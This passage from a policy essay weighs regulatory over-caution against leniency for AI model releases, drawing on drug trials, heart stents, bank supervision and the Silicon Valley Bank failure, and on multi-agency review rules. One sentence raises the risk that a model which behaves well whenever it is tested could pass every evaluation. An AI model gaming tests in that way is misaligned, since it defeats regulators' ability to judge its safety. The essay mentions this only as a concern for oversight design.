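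The best time for a pause is also uncertain. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an early pause for safety research protects more of the development that follows. Researchers may learn more from a later pause because they can study stronger models, but existing models remain dangerous until then. The paper concludes that delaying the pause is worthwhile only if stronger models make the research more productive and earlier findings would have gone out of date.

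### How lopsided the costs must be

If the possible harm is large enough, an official should restrict the product without waiting for test results, because no realistic result should change the decision. Kaivanto uses signal detection theory, a method for making decisions from noisy evidence, to work out when this is the case.

In his model, a test gives every product a score. The scores of safe and dangerous products follow two overlapping bell curves of the same width, with dangerous products scoring higher on average. The gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"), and a larger d′ means the test is better at telling dangerous products from safe ones.

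The regulator restricts every product that scores above some cutoff. The best cutoff depends on how the expected cost of wrongful approval, pH, compares with the expected cost of wrongful refusal, (1 − p)B. As the first grows relative to the second, the cutoff falls, until the regulator would restrict a product after almost any score. At that point precaution wins outright. In his illustration, Kaivanto draws the line where the regulator would restrict at least 99.6% of safe products. He doesn't state the cost ratios this requires, but his equations imply roughly the following:

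| d′ | Chance that a dangerous product outscores a safe one | Ratio of expected costs at which precaution wins outright | Ratio of harm to benefit this requires if p is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 4 to 1 | 400 to 1 |
| 1 | 76% | 25 to 1 | 2,500 to 1 |
| 2 | 92% | 1,500 to 1 | 150,000 to 1 |

The better the test, the more one kind of error must outweigh the other before an official can justify ignoring the result. An official who would restrict a model whatever a test with a d′ of 2 showed is implicitly claiming that the expected harm from allowing the model is at least 1,500 times the expected loss from refusing it.

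When a test is useless, even a slight difference in how bad each mistake would be determines the decision. Kaivanto suggests that this helps explain why debates about AI become polarised. People who don't trust the science rely on their own view of which mistake would be worse, so some want to shut AI development down and others want to remove every restriction.

### The best error rate for drug trials

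Researchers can measure over-caution more directly in medicine, where they have data on both kinds of error. Drug trials conventionally allow a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug will pass. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) calculates what that figure should be for 25 of the leading causes of early death in the United States.

They measured the harm from each error on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). The harm from approving an ineffective drug was its side effects, which they assumed were of average severity for medical treatment, or 0.07. The harm from rejecting an effective drug was the severity of the disease, which they estimated from deaths and disability among people who had it. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. They also counted the harm to trial patients who take an ineffective drug and to everyone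 who waits for an effective one. They then assumed that a drug has a 50% chance of working and found the trial size and error rate that would do the least harm on average.

For pancreatic cancer, the best error rate was 27.9%, about 11 times the conventional one. Patients with no other effective treatment lose much more when a good drug fails than when a useless one passes. The best rate was 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 14.6% for lung cancer. The conventional standard was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases, though only slightly for some, such as HIV/AIDS (2.8%). It was too lax for the other five (chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, diabetes, breast cancer, chronic kidney disease and prostate cancer), where the best rate was between 1.1% and 1.5%. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) published the final version under the same title, with ranges of 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer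 and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer.

This study compares a standard in use with the one that a fair weighing would produce, as a test of over-caution should. However, fear of blame poorly explains the pattern it found, since officials who feared blame would have little reason to be too lenient about diabetes drugs. Habit explains it better. Montazerhodjat and Lo write that the conventional figures came to medicine from other industries, particularly manufacturing, and any single figure will be too strict for some diseases and too lax for others.

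The numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. Raising the assumed chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works from 50% to 60% raises the best error rate from 27.9% to 51.2%. The study also assumes that ineffective drugs are equally harmful whatever disease they are meant to treat.

### Heart stents in the United States and Europe

In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) studied coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold open narrowed heart arteries, using a difference between US and EU regulation. Both systems required evidence that a stent was safe. The FDA also required proof that it was effective, which usually meant a large randomised trial. In Europe, private certifiers approved stents based on smaller and cheaper studies.

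The researchers had monthly prices and sales from 372 American and 416 European hospitals between 2004 and 2013. Where they could find published trials, the median stent had been tested on 1,313 patients before it entered the American market, compared with 280 in Europe. But European doctors could choose from an average of 39 stents, compared with 11 for American doctors. Stents that reached both markets arrived in the United States an average of ten months later.

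To find out whether the extra testing was useful, Grennan and Town looked at stents that were already on sale in Europe while their makers ran trials for the FDA. If doctors were learning from those trials, European use of these stents should have become steadier and, on average, risen. Both changes occurred, but neither occurred for stents that were not in American trials, even though doctors had been about equally uncertain about both groups at the start.

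The researchers then used a model of the market to estimate how much patients and manufacturers would gain or lose from longer trials. The best policy was to require trials 16–17 months longer than Europe did, and American policy was not statistically distinguishable from this optimum. Europe was too lax, and longer trials would have raised the total value of its stent market by about 4–6%, or 1–3% after allowing for what European doctors were already learning from American trials.

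The FDA was slower than its European counterparts and left doctors with fewer products, but for stents it does not seem to have been over-cautious. Peltzman reached the opposite conclusion about the 1962 drug law, though he studied different products in a different period.

The stent study is of limited use as a guide to AI because both regions screened stents for safety. It therefore measures the value of additional evidence about effectiveness and cannot show how strict a safety regulator should be. It also leaves out how the rules affect which stents companies invent. Grennan and Town warn against applying their result directly to other products. If doctors had learned only a fifth as much from each month of trials, the best extension to the trials would have been a month or less.

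They also found that European doctors learned almost nothing from ordinary use of the stents, because nobody systematically recorded which stents led to which results. If learning after approval had been free and as informative as a trial, the extra trials would have been unnecessary and the value of the market would have risen by 15–18%. The caution warranted before release therefore depends on how well somebody monitors the product afterwards. AI developers can observe how people use models that run on their own servers, but they lose that ability when anyone can download the model.

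### Why these methods do not yet work for AI

Catastrophes are too rare for the trial-based approach. Showing that the chance of one is below 0.1% per release would take about 3,000 releases without a catastrophe, and by then the models would have changed so much that the early releases would be a poor guide to the later ones.

Officials also get little data on the models they refuse. Grennan and Town could study stents in Europe that American doctors were not yet allowed to use, but nobody can observe the users of a model withheld everywhere. When developers release a model later in Britain than in the United States, researchers could estimate what British businesses lose from the delay. They would miss much of the harm the model causes, though, because criminals who have it in one country can attack a hospital in another. Researchers might learn something from a competitor's later release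 of a similar model, but defenders would have had time to prepare by then.

Experts also disagree about H. In the earlier example, an official who puts the harm at 1,000 should wait for the test and one who puts it at 100 should not, so each can honestly think the other is making a mistake. Kaivanto expects interest groups to fight over such numbers. He also argues that a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to list everything that could be lost by approving or refusing it, so he thinks his method suits specific applications of AI better than the underlying models.

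Outsiders can still find some mistakes without knowing H. If officials restrict one model and leave an equally dangerous and equally useful one on the market, no value of H justifies both decisions. Anthropic argued along these lines in June 2026 when it said other public models could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Even if that was true, Fable might have been more dangerous in other ways. Outsiders can also ask what officials expected to learn from a delay and which result would have changed their minds.

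### The case for strict licensing and the cost of delay

Supporters of strict licensing worry most about harms that cannot be put right afterwards. A 2026 essay in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, bases this argument on company law. Shareholders can lose no more than they have invested, and the essay argues that this is acceptable only because insurance, regulation or compensation funds cover the damage a company does to others. It concludes that the government has to act beforehand, because victims could not be compensated after a catastrophe on the scale that AI companies themselves warn about. The essay proposes a federal licence that would require independent evaluation before deployment and let the government pause training or deployment, regardless of the company's contracts.

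Limited liability can make a developer too willing to take risks, just as fear of blame can make an official too reluctant to take them. Suppose a company worth 100 is considering releasing a model that would earn it 10 if safe and cause 1,000 of harm if dangerous. If society also gains 10 from a safe release, releasing the model is worthwhile for society only if the probability of danger is below about 1%. The shareholders can lose only 100, so for them it is worthwhile at any probability below about 9%. A regulator that seems over-cautious to the company may be counting the 900 of harm that the shareholders would not bear.

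The essay also cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that "things go really, really badly" at 25%. If a single model were that risky, it would be right to refuse it whenever the harm was more than three times the benefit. But Amodei was talking about how AI will turn out overall, and the chance that any one model causes a disaster is presumably much lower.

The essay adds that licensing made the drug, aviation and nuclear industries safer without destroying them. But an industry's survival does not show that its regulator weighed wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals fairly. Refusals can also cause irreparable harm. Drug companies survived the FDA's delay in approving beta blockers, but some patients died waiting for the drugs.

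Opponents of strict licensing often object that China or less careful companies will race ahead. The essay argues that governments can solve this with a verifiable agreement, since a handful of factories make the most advanced chips and training a frontier model requires huge data centres. But no such agreement exists, and the essay reports that after meeting Xi Jinping in September, Trump rejected cooperation on AI beyond a channel for communicating about incidents. Until governments reach one, an American refusal to license a model will prevent only part of the harm.

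Delay can also weaken defences. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It subtracts a yearly penalty for delay and includes the harm that occurs before release. It also considers whether defenders get the model through early access, find a substitute later or never get one, and whether adversaries have a comparable model by then. On this accounting, delay can help if defenders use the time to fix their software, but it does harm if they wait while attackers get similar abilities elsewhere. The June 2026 restrictions also made defenders wait, because Anthropic's partners lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks.

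## When fear of blame makes regulators lenient

An official who has already approved a product faces different incentives from one who is still deciding. If the product turns out to be dangerous, restricting it protects the public but also shows that the approval was a mistake. The official may prefer to leave the problem alone and hope it goes away. Economists use the term forbearance for a regulator's choice not to act on a problem it knows about. They have studied it mostly in banking, where regulators inspect the same banks for years and sometimes have to close them.

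### A bank regulator with a mistake to hide

Arnoud Boot and Anjan Thakor modelled this problem in *Self-Interested Bank Regulation* (1993). In their model, a bank invests government-insured deposits over two periods. During the first period, the regulator monitors the bank's investments and can order it to change one that is too risky. After that period, the regulator sees how much capital (the owners' own money) the bank has left and decides whether to close it.

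It can make sense to close a bank that still has some capital, because owners with little to lose will gamble. Suppose the bank can make a bet with a 40% chance of gaining 10 and a 60% chance of losing 10, for an average loss of 2. Owners with 10 of capital would bear the whole loss, so they would turn the bet down. Owners with only 2 of capital can still gain 10, but they can't lose more than 2 because the deposit insurer pays the rest. They gain 2.8 on average, so they take the bet. In this example, owners will gamble once their capital falls below about 6.7, and a regulator who cared only about the public would close the bank at that point.

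Boot and Thakor's regulator also wants a reputation for monitoring banks well. Outsiders can't observe this skill directly, but a closure suggests that the regulator missed something earlier. Suppose outsiders think there is a 50% chance that the regulator is skilled. If a skilled regulator ends up with a failing bank 5% of the time and an unskilled one 20% of the time, a closure would lead them to lower that chance to 20%. If the regulator waits, the bank may win its gamble, and nobody will learn how close it came to failing. The regulator therefore lets the bank's capital fall further than it should. Because closure is less of a threat, the bank also takes more risk in the first period.

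Harsher criticism makes this worse if it leads regulators to care more about their reputation but not more about the public. However, a regulator who cared only about the public could also delay closing a bank, because the closure might make depositors doubt other banks that the same regulator vetted and withdraw their money from sound ones. A slow closure therefore doesn't prove that a regulator is protecting itself.

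### Avoiding complaints from the industry

Regulators may go easy on a company even when they have no earlier mistake to hide. The economist George Hilton suggested in 1972 that they choose whatever produces the least complaint, which he called "minimal squawk" behaviour. Leaver, in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2007, final version 2009), turned the idea into a model and tested it on the commissions that regulate electricity prices in US states.

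In Leaver's model, an official decides whether to reopen an electricity company's prices. If the company's costs have fallen, the official should be tough and seek a price cut. If costs have risen, the official should be generous and leave prices alone. The company knows its costs, but the official has only an estimate, which is more accurate if the official is skilled. The official wants to decide well but also wants to look skilled to peers and future employers. The company exploits this by threatening to publicise any tough decision that turns out to be wrong, while keeping quiet about generous ones.

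Suppose skilled officials are right 90% of the time and unskilled ones 60%, and peers start by giving any official a 50% chance of being skilled. If all officials followed their own estimates, a tough decision that proved right would raise that chance to 60%, and one that proved wrong would lower it to 20%. After a tough decision, an unskilled official would end up at 44% on average and a skilled one at 56%. After a generous decision, peers would learn nothing and the figure would stay at 50%. The unskilled official therefore has a reason to be generous even when the evidence favours being tough. But if unskilled officials were always generous, peers would take any tough decision as proof of skill, so unskilled officials would want to be tough. Leaver found that they end up being too generous some of the time, and more often when they care more about their reputation.

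The bias arises because some kinds of mistakes are more likely to become public than others. If the company exposed only mistaken generosity, unskilled officials would become too tough. The bias would disappear if the public learned the quality of every decision or of none.

Leaver tested the model by comparing commissioners with longer and shorter terms. Commissioners with short terms will soon be looking for another job, so they should care more about their reputation and launch fewer price reviews when costs are falling. A model of bribery instead predicts fewer reviews from commissioners with long terms, because companies have more time to build a corrupt relationship with them.

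The data covered 99 companies in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. Extending a term from five years to six was associated with a rise of about 6 percentage points in a company's chance of facing a review in a given year. The rise was about 12 points for companies whose costs had fallen most, and there was no effect for those whose costs had risen most. In the five states that changed their terms, mostly by shortening them, the share of companies facing a review fell from 64% in 1982 to 5% in 1990. In 24 states that kept terms of at least six years, it fell less, from 57% to 25%.

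Each extra year was also associated with electricity prices about 0.07 cents lower per kilowatt-hour. Leaver estimated that this saved an average household about $20 a year. That assumes the household used roughly 30,800 kilowatt-hours, about three times a realistic figure, so the saving was probably nearer $6.

These results are stronger evidence against bribery than for fear of criticism. Commissioners with longer terms may also launch more reviews because they have more experience. Leaver replied that reviews fell abruptly after states shortened terms, before commissioners had lost any experience. The records don't consistently show whether the company or the commission asked for a review, though the lower prices suggest that companies seeking increases did not cause the pattern.

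### What supervisors knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, whose customers were mostly technology companies, failed on March 10, 2023, a day after depositors withdrew more than $40 billion. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was its main federal supervisor and published a review of its own conduct on April 28.

Supervisors had noticed many of the bank's weaknesses. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*, the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. It had tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, and had been exceeding its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. Yet supervisors rated it satisfactory or better in every category each year from 2017 to 2021. They acted slowly after that:

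| Date | What supervisors did |
|---|---|
| July 2021 | Rated the bank's parent company satisfactory in every category |
| November 2021 | Issued six findings about its ability to meet withdrawals |
| May 2022 | Issued three findings about its board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | Downgraded the bank for the first time since 2017 |
| November 2022 | Issued a formal finding on interest-rate risk, after raising weaknesses only informally in earlier examinations |
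| March 2023 | Were still drafting an enforcement agreement, after more than seven months, when the bank failed |

The decision that best fits Boot and Thakor's model came in late 2021. A larger team, which had taken over because the bank had passed $100 billion in assets, considered rating the bank's governance deficient. The team and its superiors decided they lacked the support for a downgrade because the previous team had given the bank a satisfactory rating only a few months earlier. In interviews, staff gave several reasons for the delay, including what the Federal Reserve summarised as a "reluctance to overturn a recent rating".

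The new team had not issued that rating, so it had no mistake to hide. It may have been protecting colleagues or the institution, or thought that reversing a rating so quickly would look arbitrary. Staff at the Federal Reserve's headquarters in Washington also helped decide the bank's ratings while grading the San Francisco office that supervised it. The review warned that this dual role might make San Francisco's staff defer to Washington. In 2022, the Washington staff gave the office's supervision of large banks the top mark.

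Other reasons for the delay are closer to Leaver's model. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks, show due process and meet a higher standard of proof before criticising a bank. In 2021 they dropped a planned enforcement agreement about the bank's computer systems because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. Some causes had little to do with blame. Scheduled hours of supervision fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, and officials needed agreement from several offices before acting. According to the review, the root cause of the delays was "difficult to ascertain".

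### Disagreements over the reasons

Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, commissioned the review. In a cover letter (Federal Reserve, 2023), he wrote that supervisors had kept gathering evidence while the weaknesses were clear and growing, and called for a culture that lets them act under uncertainty. According to the law firm Davis Polk's summary, the review blamed the staff's failures on looser rules following a 2018 law and on pressure under the previous vice chair to supervise less assertively.

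That explanation was convenient for Barr. KQED reported that he took over in July 2022 from Randal Quarles, who oversaw the rule changes in 2019. But Barr was in charge for most of the seven months that supervisors spent drafting the enforcement agreement. The staff who wrote the review had not supervised the bank, but they had only about six weeks to complete it, and the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) cautioned that they were writing with the benefit of hindsight.

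Critics disputed different parts of the account. Bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* called the review's most interesting conclusions its most nebulous, citing the alleged shift in supervisory policy. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* accepted that supervision had failed but blamed inflation and the Fed's own interest-rate rises instead of the 2018 law. The Federal Reserve OIG (2023), the Fed's internal watchdog, found that supervision had not kept up with Silicon Valley Bank's growth. It also faulted supervisors for not examining how rising rates would affect the bank's investments, the ABA Banking Journal reported.

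A witness told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that supervisors had drifted from checking banks' financial safety towards something like management consulting, so tougher supervision alone would not help. The list of unresolved findings gives this some support. About a dozen were about computer systems and data security, six were about the bank's ability to meet withdrawals, and only one was about interest-rate risk. If supervisors were looking at the wrong things, fear of blame explains less of the failure, though it could still help explain why they took so long to downgrade the bank over the problems they had found.

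### Forcing supervisors to act

During the 1980s, regulators let many insolvent savings institutions stay open, and taxpayers eventually paid more than $100 billion. Congress tried to limit such forbearance with a 1991 law that introduced "prompt corrective action", which requires supervisors to intervene when a bank's capital falls to set levels. The Cato Institute's *Bank Failures, Systemic Risk, Bank Regulation* argues that quick action treats a failing bank's creditors more equally, because a bank whose assets are worth less than it owes can't pay everyone in full and on time.

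The law uses several measures of capital. On the simplest, a bank is undercapitalised if its capital is below 4% of its assets. It must then limit its growth, generally stop paying dividends and submit a plan to restore its capital. If its capital is below 3%, supervisors must take tougher steps, such as making the bank raise money or sell itself. A bank is critically undercapitalised if its tangible equity (a stricter measure of the owners' money) is 2% of its assets or less. Supervisors generally have 90 days to put it into receivership or conservatorship, unless they document why another course would better protect the deposit insurance fund.

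These rules shift blame toward inaction, because a supervisor who closes a bank when its capital falls to 2% of its assets can say that the law required it, while one who does nothing has to explain why. But supervisors can still delay closing a bank by accepting an optimistic valuation of its assets.

The evidence on the law's effects is mixed. *The Impact of FDICIA and Prompt Corrective Action on Bank Capital and Risk* (Aggarwal and Jacques, 2001) found that banks raised their capital in response, without taking on offsetting credit risk. *Bank Regulation* (Government Accountability Office, 2011), which examined the financial crisis, was less favourable. Every bank that went through the law's corrective process because of low capital and then failed caused losses to the insurance fund, and these were similar, as a share of assets, to the losses from failed banks that had not gone through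 it. One reason is that capital falls late, because a bank may make bad loans for years before it reports the losses.

Prompt corrective action was never triggered at Silicon Valley Bank before the run. In August 2022 supervisors gave its parent company the highest rating for capital. Under the rules in force before 2019, the parent would have had to count losses on some securities it had not sold, which would have lowered its reported capital by $1.9 billion in December 2022. Forcing supervisors to act when a measure crosses a threshold therefore works only if the measure shows the problem in time.

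### Recent changes in US bank supervision

Michelle Bowman became the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision in June 2025. That autumn, the Fed told its examiners to focus on serious financial risks and spend less time on procedures and paperwork. It also planned to cut supervisory staff in Washington by about 30% by the end of 2026. In October 2025, two other federal bank regulators proposed a similar focus on financial harm.

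In November 2025 the Federal Reserve changed how it rates large banks. Previously, a bank with one deficient rating out of three no longer counted as "well managed", and supervisors were expected to begin enforcement. Now a bank can have one deficient rating and still count as well managed, unless that rating is the lowest possible, and supervisors are no longer expected to begin enforcement.

Supporters of these changes argue, much as the witness at the House hearing did, that examiners who spend less time on paperwork might notice a large interest-rate risk sooner, and that a bank with plenty of money shouldn't lose privileges over a weakness in its procedures. Barr, who had stayed on as a governor, opposed the new ratings. Opponents argue that poor management often shows up before losses do. In August 2022, Silicon Valley Bank's parent had only one deficient rating, for governance, so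 it would have remained "well managed" under the new system. But the old system did little good in that case, because the enforcement agreement never reached the bank.

Leaver's model gives another reason for concern. If examiners need more proof to criticise a bank but none to leave it alone, those who are unsure have more reason to leave it alone. It is hard to test whether the sharper focus makes up for this until banks come under stress again.

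### Leniency caused by blame and leniency caused by capture

A regulator might also be lenient because of capture, which means serving the industry instead of the public. *A Regulator's Career Option* (2026) models a regulator who hopes to work for the company they oversee. The future job is like a call option, which pays off if the company's value rises but costs its holder nothing further if the value falls. Such an option is usually worth more when the company is riskier, so the regulator can gain by sending signals that encourage the company to borrow more. The paper illustrates this with a calibration but does not test it on real regulators' careers.

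A captured regulator is likely to favour the company both before and after approving its product, whereas one who fears blame may be strict before approval and lenient afterwards. The Federal Reserve's review found no evidence of unethical behaviour by Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors, which makes bribery unlikely but doesn't rule out sympathy for the industry.

The difference matters because the remedies conflict. Short terms and bans on later industry jobs are meant to limit capture, but short terms may increase the fear of criticism. Leaver did not recommend jobs for life because her data could not rule out that both motives were present.

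### Which way fear of blame pushes an AI regulator

Fear of blame makes officials too lenient when acting would expose an earlier approval as a mistake, when the company would complain loudly, or when any harm would be hard to trace to their inaction. It makes them too cautious when outsiders can trace harm to an approval but rarely notice the harm caused by a refusal.

The earlier formula for an official who cares only about blame can include these pressures. It compared the expected blame for harm, p × aH, with the expected blame for lost benefits, (1 − p) × bB. Now let r be the blame for revealing that the approval was a mistake. The official withdraws an approved model when:

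p × aH > (1 − p) × bB + r

With the earlier numbers (B = 1, H = 9, a = 1, b = 0.1), an official with no earlier approval to defend (r = 0) withdraws any model with more than about a 1.1% chance of being dangerous. If r is 1, the official withdraws a model only when that chance exceeds about 12%. The fair threshold is still 10%, so raising r from 0 to 1 turns an official who was too strict into one who is too lenient. With b at 0.1, the official becomes too lenient once r passes about 0.8, but if complaints from users and the developer raise b to 0.5, this happens once r passes 0.45. Officials who expect to leave before any harm appears have a lower a, which also makes them more lenient.

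Before a model is released, officials usually have no approval to defend, so the main pressure towards leniency comes from the developer. INSEAD Knowledge's *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech* argued in 2023 that the knowledge gap between companies and regulators is even wider in AI than in finance. This gives developers the advantage that electricity companies have in Leaver's model. When the government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic named other models that could reproduce the exploit. If the government had wrongly left a dangerous model alone, its developer would have had much less reason to publicise the mistake. Outsiders can partly correct this imbalance, as Amazon's researchers did when they found the jailbreak.

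After a model is released, fear of blame can make officials more reluctant to restrict it if one of them has already approved it. No official had formally approved Fable 5 before June 12, so restricting it did not reverse a decision. But after Lutnick lifted the controls, restricting the model again over a more serious jailbreak would have raised the question of why he had cleared it. The White House's denial that it had approved GPT-5.6 left officials freer to restrict that model later.

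The European Commission can likewise order a recall without contradicting itself, because it does not approve frontier models before release. An approval system would take away that advantage, and the Silicon Valley Bank case suggests that giving a decision to a new team may not restore it. Officials might find it easier to reverse an approval if the developer had since changed the model, because they could say the original decision had been right.

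## Dividing the decision among several public regulators

One argument for dividing oversight among several regulators is that an agency that approved a product has a reason to leave it on the market, since withdrawing it could expose the agency's own mistake. An agency that had no part in the approval doesn't have that reason. Another argument is that two reviewers can catch each other's errors.

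How well it works to divide the decision among several regulators depends on how their individual decisions are combined. Under an all-must-agree rule, any one regulator can block a model's release. Under an any-may-approve rule, one regulator's approval is enough for release.

### How each rule trades one error for the other

Suppose each reviewer approves 80% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones, and reviewers make mistakes independently. If two reviewers must both approve a model, the second approves 80% of the safe models that the first approved, so 64% of all safe models pass. The last two columns of the table assume that 10 of every 100 models are dangerous.

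| Rule | Safe models approved | Dangerous models approved | Wrongful refusals per 100 models | Wrongful approvals per 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 10% | 18 | 1 |
| Two reviewers, all must agree | 64% | 1% | 32.4 | 0.1 |
| Two reviewers, any may approve | 96% | 19% | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| Three reviewers, majority decides | 89.6% | 2.8% | 9.4 | 0.3 |

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz (1986) compared "hierarchies", in which a project needs every reviewer's approval, with "polyarchies", in which a project that one reviewer rejects can go to another. A draft of the paper (Sah and Stiglitz 1985) showed that a polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones than a hierarchy, however one defines good and bad. If each of two reviewers approves a project with probability p, the gap between the two systems' approval rates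 is 2p(1 − p). In the example, that is 32 percentage points for safe models and 18 for dangerous ones.

So neither rule is better in general. If 10 in every 100 models are dangerous, the any-may-approve rule releases 28.8 more safe models and 1.8 more dangerous ones than the all-must-agree rule. The two rules do equally well if the harm from a dangerous model is 16 times the benefit of a safe one. Any-may-approve is better if the harm is 9 times the benefit, as in the earlier examples, and all-must-agree is much better if it is 1,000 times. Sah and Stiglitz also found that a better pool of projects favours the any-may-approve rule, which they call polyarchy. If only 2 models in 100 were dangerous, the break-even point would rise from 16 to about 87.

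Three reviewers deciding by majority make fewer errors of both kinds than a single reviewer, because one mistaken reviewer can't decide the outcome. In this example, majority rule is best for three reviewers if the harm is between about 4 and 128 times the benefit. Above that, all three should have to agree. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) studied this choice more generally in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, looking for the best committee size and level of consensus when extra reviews cost money.

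Extra reviews also take time. If agencies review models one after another, then under the all-must-agree rule the second agency reviews the 73 models in 100 that the first approved, while under the any-may-approve rule it reviews only the 27 that the first refused. The all-must-agree rule can therefore delay most safe models even if they are eventually approved.

Either rule has the opposite effect when regulators are deciding whether to restrict a product already on sale. If two agencies must both agree to withdraw a model, either one can keep it on the market. If each independently recognises 90% of dangerous models, they would withdraw only 81% of them. The other 19% would stay on sale, the same share that the any-may-approve rule would let through. Supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank had this problem when they needed several offices to agree before they could act.

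### Landau's case for duplication and Heimann's correction

The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that giving two agencies the same job, which governments often treat as waste, can make government more reliable. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022) quotes a passage in which he drew on a proof by the mathematician John von Neumann. Each added backup multiplies a system's chance of failure by a fraction, so a modest number of backups can make the system much more reliable.

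The example follows Landau's pattern. Under the all-must-agree rule, the share of dangerous models approved falls from 10% with one reviewer to 1% with two and 0.1% with three. But the share of safe models approved also falls, from 80% to 64% and then 51%. Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, extended Landau's theory to cover both kinds of error and applied it to NASA before and after the space shuttle Challenger was lost in January 1986.

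NASA's launch procedure had several levels of review, and formally an objection at any level could stop a launch. The night before Challenger flew, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against launching because cold weather might stop the rubber seals from working. NASA managers challenged the advice and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. The officials who made the final decision never heard about the objection. The seals failed and all seven astronauts died. The higher levels of review gave no protection because managers lower down had not passed on the warning.

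Those managers were also under pressure to keep to a crowded launch schedule. In *Acceptable Risks* (1997), Heimann compared NASA with the FDA because politicians expected both agencies to avoid major accidents without holding back useful technology. An agency can't meet both expectations just by adding approvals, because each additional required approval makes wrongful refusals more likely.

### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

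A second agency helps little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose both agencies rely on one shared test and reach the same decision half the time, and judge independently the rest of the time. Under the all-must-agree rule, they approve 5.5% of dangerous models, compared with 1% if they always judge independently. If they always rely on the shared test, they approve 10%, and the second agency only adds delay.

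Shared mistakes are a serious risk in AI because few public bodies can test a frontier model. If several agencies rely on one testing institute's results, they will all miss whatever it missed. Separate tests may not help if they resemble each other, since a model that behaves well whenever it is tested could pass them all.

Fear can also make reviewers err in the same direction. Suppose criminals use an AI model to shut down a hospital, and the news coverage frightens every reviewer into approving only 50% of safe models and 2% of dangerous ones. Under the all-must-agree rule, two frightened reviewers approve 25% of safe models, down from 64%. Under the any-may-approve rule, they approve 75% of safe models and about 4% of dangerous ones, fairly close to what one calm reviewer would do. An any-may-approve rule can therefore offset over-caution that affects every agency, while an all-must-agree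 rule makes it worse.

If some officials fear blame more than others, requiring all of them to agree leaves the decision to the most fearful one. If any one of them can approve, the decision falls to the least fearful, who may simply be the official closest to the industry.

### Reviewers who rely on each other

Reviewers may also work less carefully because they expect someone else to catch their mistakes. If each of two reviewers lets through more than about 32% of dangerous models, the pair will let through more under the all-must-agree rule than one careful reviewer who lets through 10%.

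Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, modelled a political leader who decides how many agencies should handle a task. The agencies choose how hard to work and may disagree with the leader about policy. Giving the task to several agencies can help a leader whose policy aims they don't share. It helps less if even one agency largely shares those aims, and several agencies may then achieve less than one would alone because each leaves the work to the others.

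Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review* describes something similar in universities, where adding stages to a review occasionally produced a worse decision than a single stage would have. An anecdote about academic bureaucracy is weak evidence about regulators, but for any AI approval that needs several signatures, it raises the practical question of how many signatories examined the model themselves.

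### How division changes blame

Sharing a decision can also mean sharing the blame for it. An official who cares only about blame, and who is the last of several asked to approve a model, therefore has a reason to sign. All the signatories are responsible if the model proves dangerous, whereas if the official refuses, critics know exactly who blocked it.

With the earlier numbers (B = 1, H = 9, b = 0.1), an official who decides alone approves a model only if its chance of being dangerous is below about 1.1%. If critics divide the blame for a wrongful approval equally among the signatories, the threshold rises to 2.2% with two signatories and reaches the fair threshold of 10% with ten. With twenty it is about 18%, so officials approve models they should refuse. A developer can also raise the threshold by publicly naming the official who refused. If its complaints raise b to 0.5, the threshold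 reaches 10% with only two signatories.

Critics may hold every signatory fully responsible rather than divide the blame among them. If so, each official's threshold stays at 1.1%, and the developer has to persuade several officials who fear blame instead of one.

Under an any-may-approve rule, an official who approves a model after another agency has refused it can't share the blame, and critics will ask why the official ignored a warning. If this doubles the blame for a wrongful approval, the official's threshold falls to about 0.55%. The second agency may then refuse nearly everything the first one refused, which defeats the purpose of having a second agency.

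Some deference to another agency is reasonable. In the example with 10 dangerous models in 100, one refusal raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 33%. But if a second, independent review is favourable, the chance falls to about 6%, and approving the model is right if the harm is nine times the benefit. Officials could follow their own evidence more easily if each agency had to record its decision before learning the others' decisions.

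### Federal and state examiners at the same banks

American bank supervision is an unusually good test of whether regulators apply the same rules in the same way. A bank chartered by a state has both a state and a federal supervisor. After a 1994 law encouraged supervisors to avoid duplicating work, the two began taking turns examining many of these banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. Because the schedule was set in advance, a bank could not choose the easier examiner when it was in trouble.

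In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) compared the ratings, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), that federal and state examiners gave the same bank. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners partly reversed those downgrades by raising ratings more often.

In a draft of the study, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) reported that federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades but only 45% of upgrades in examinations between 1996 and 2010. The gap was widest in ratings of a bank's management, where examiners have the most discretion. Banks also reported more overdue loans and held more capital after a federal examination. Some began adjusting their accounts about six months before one was due.

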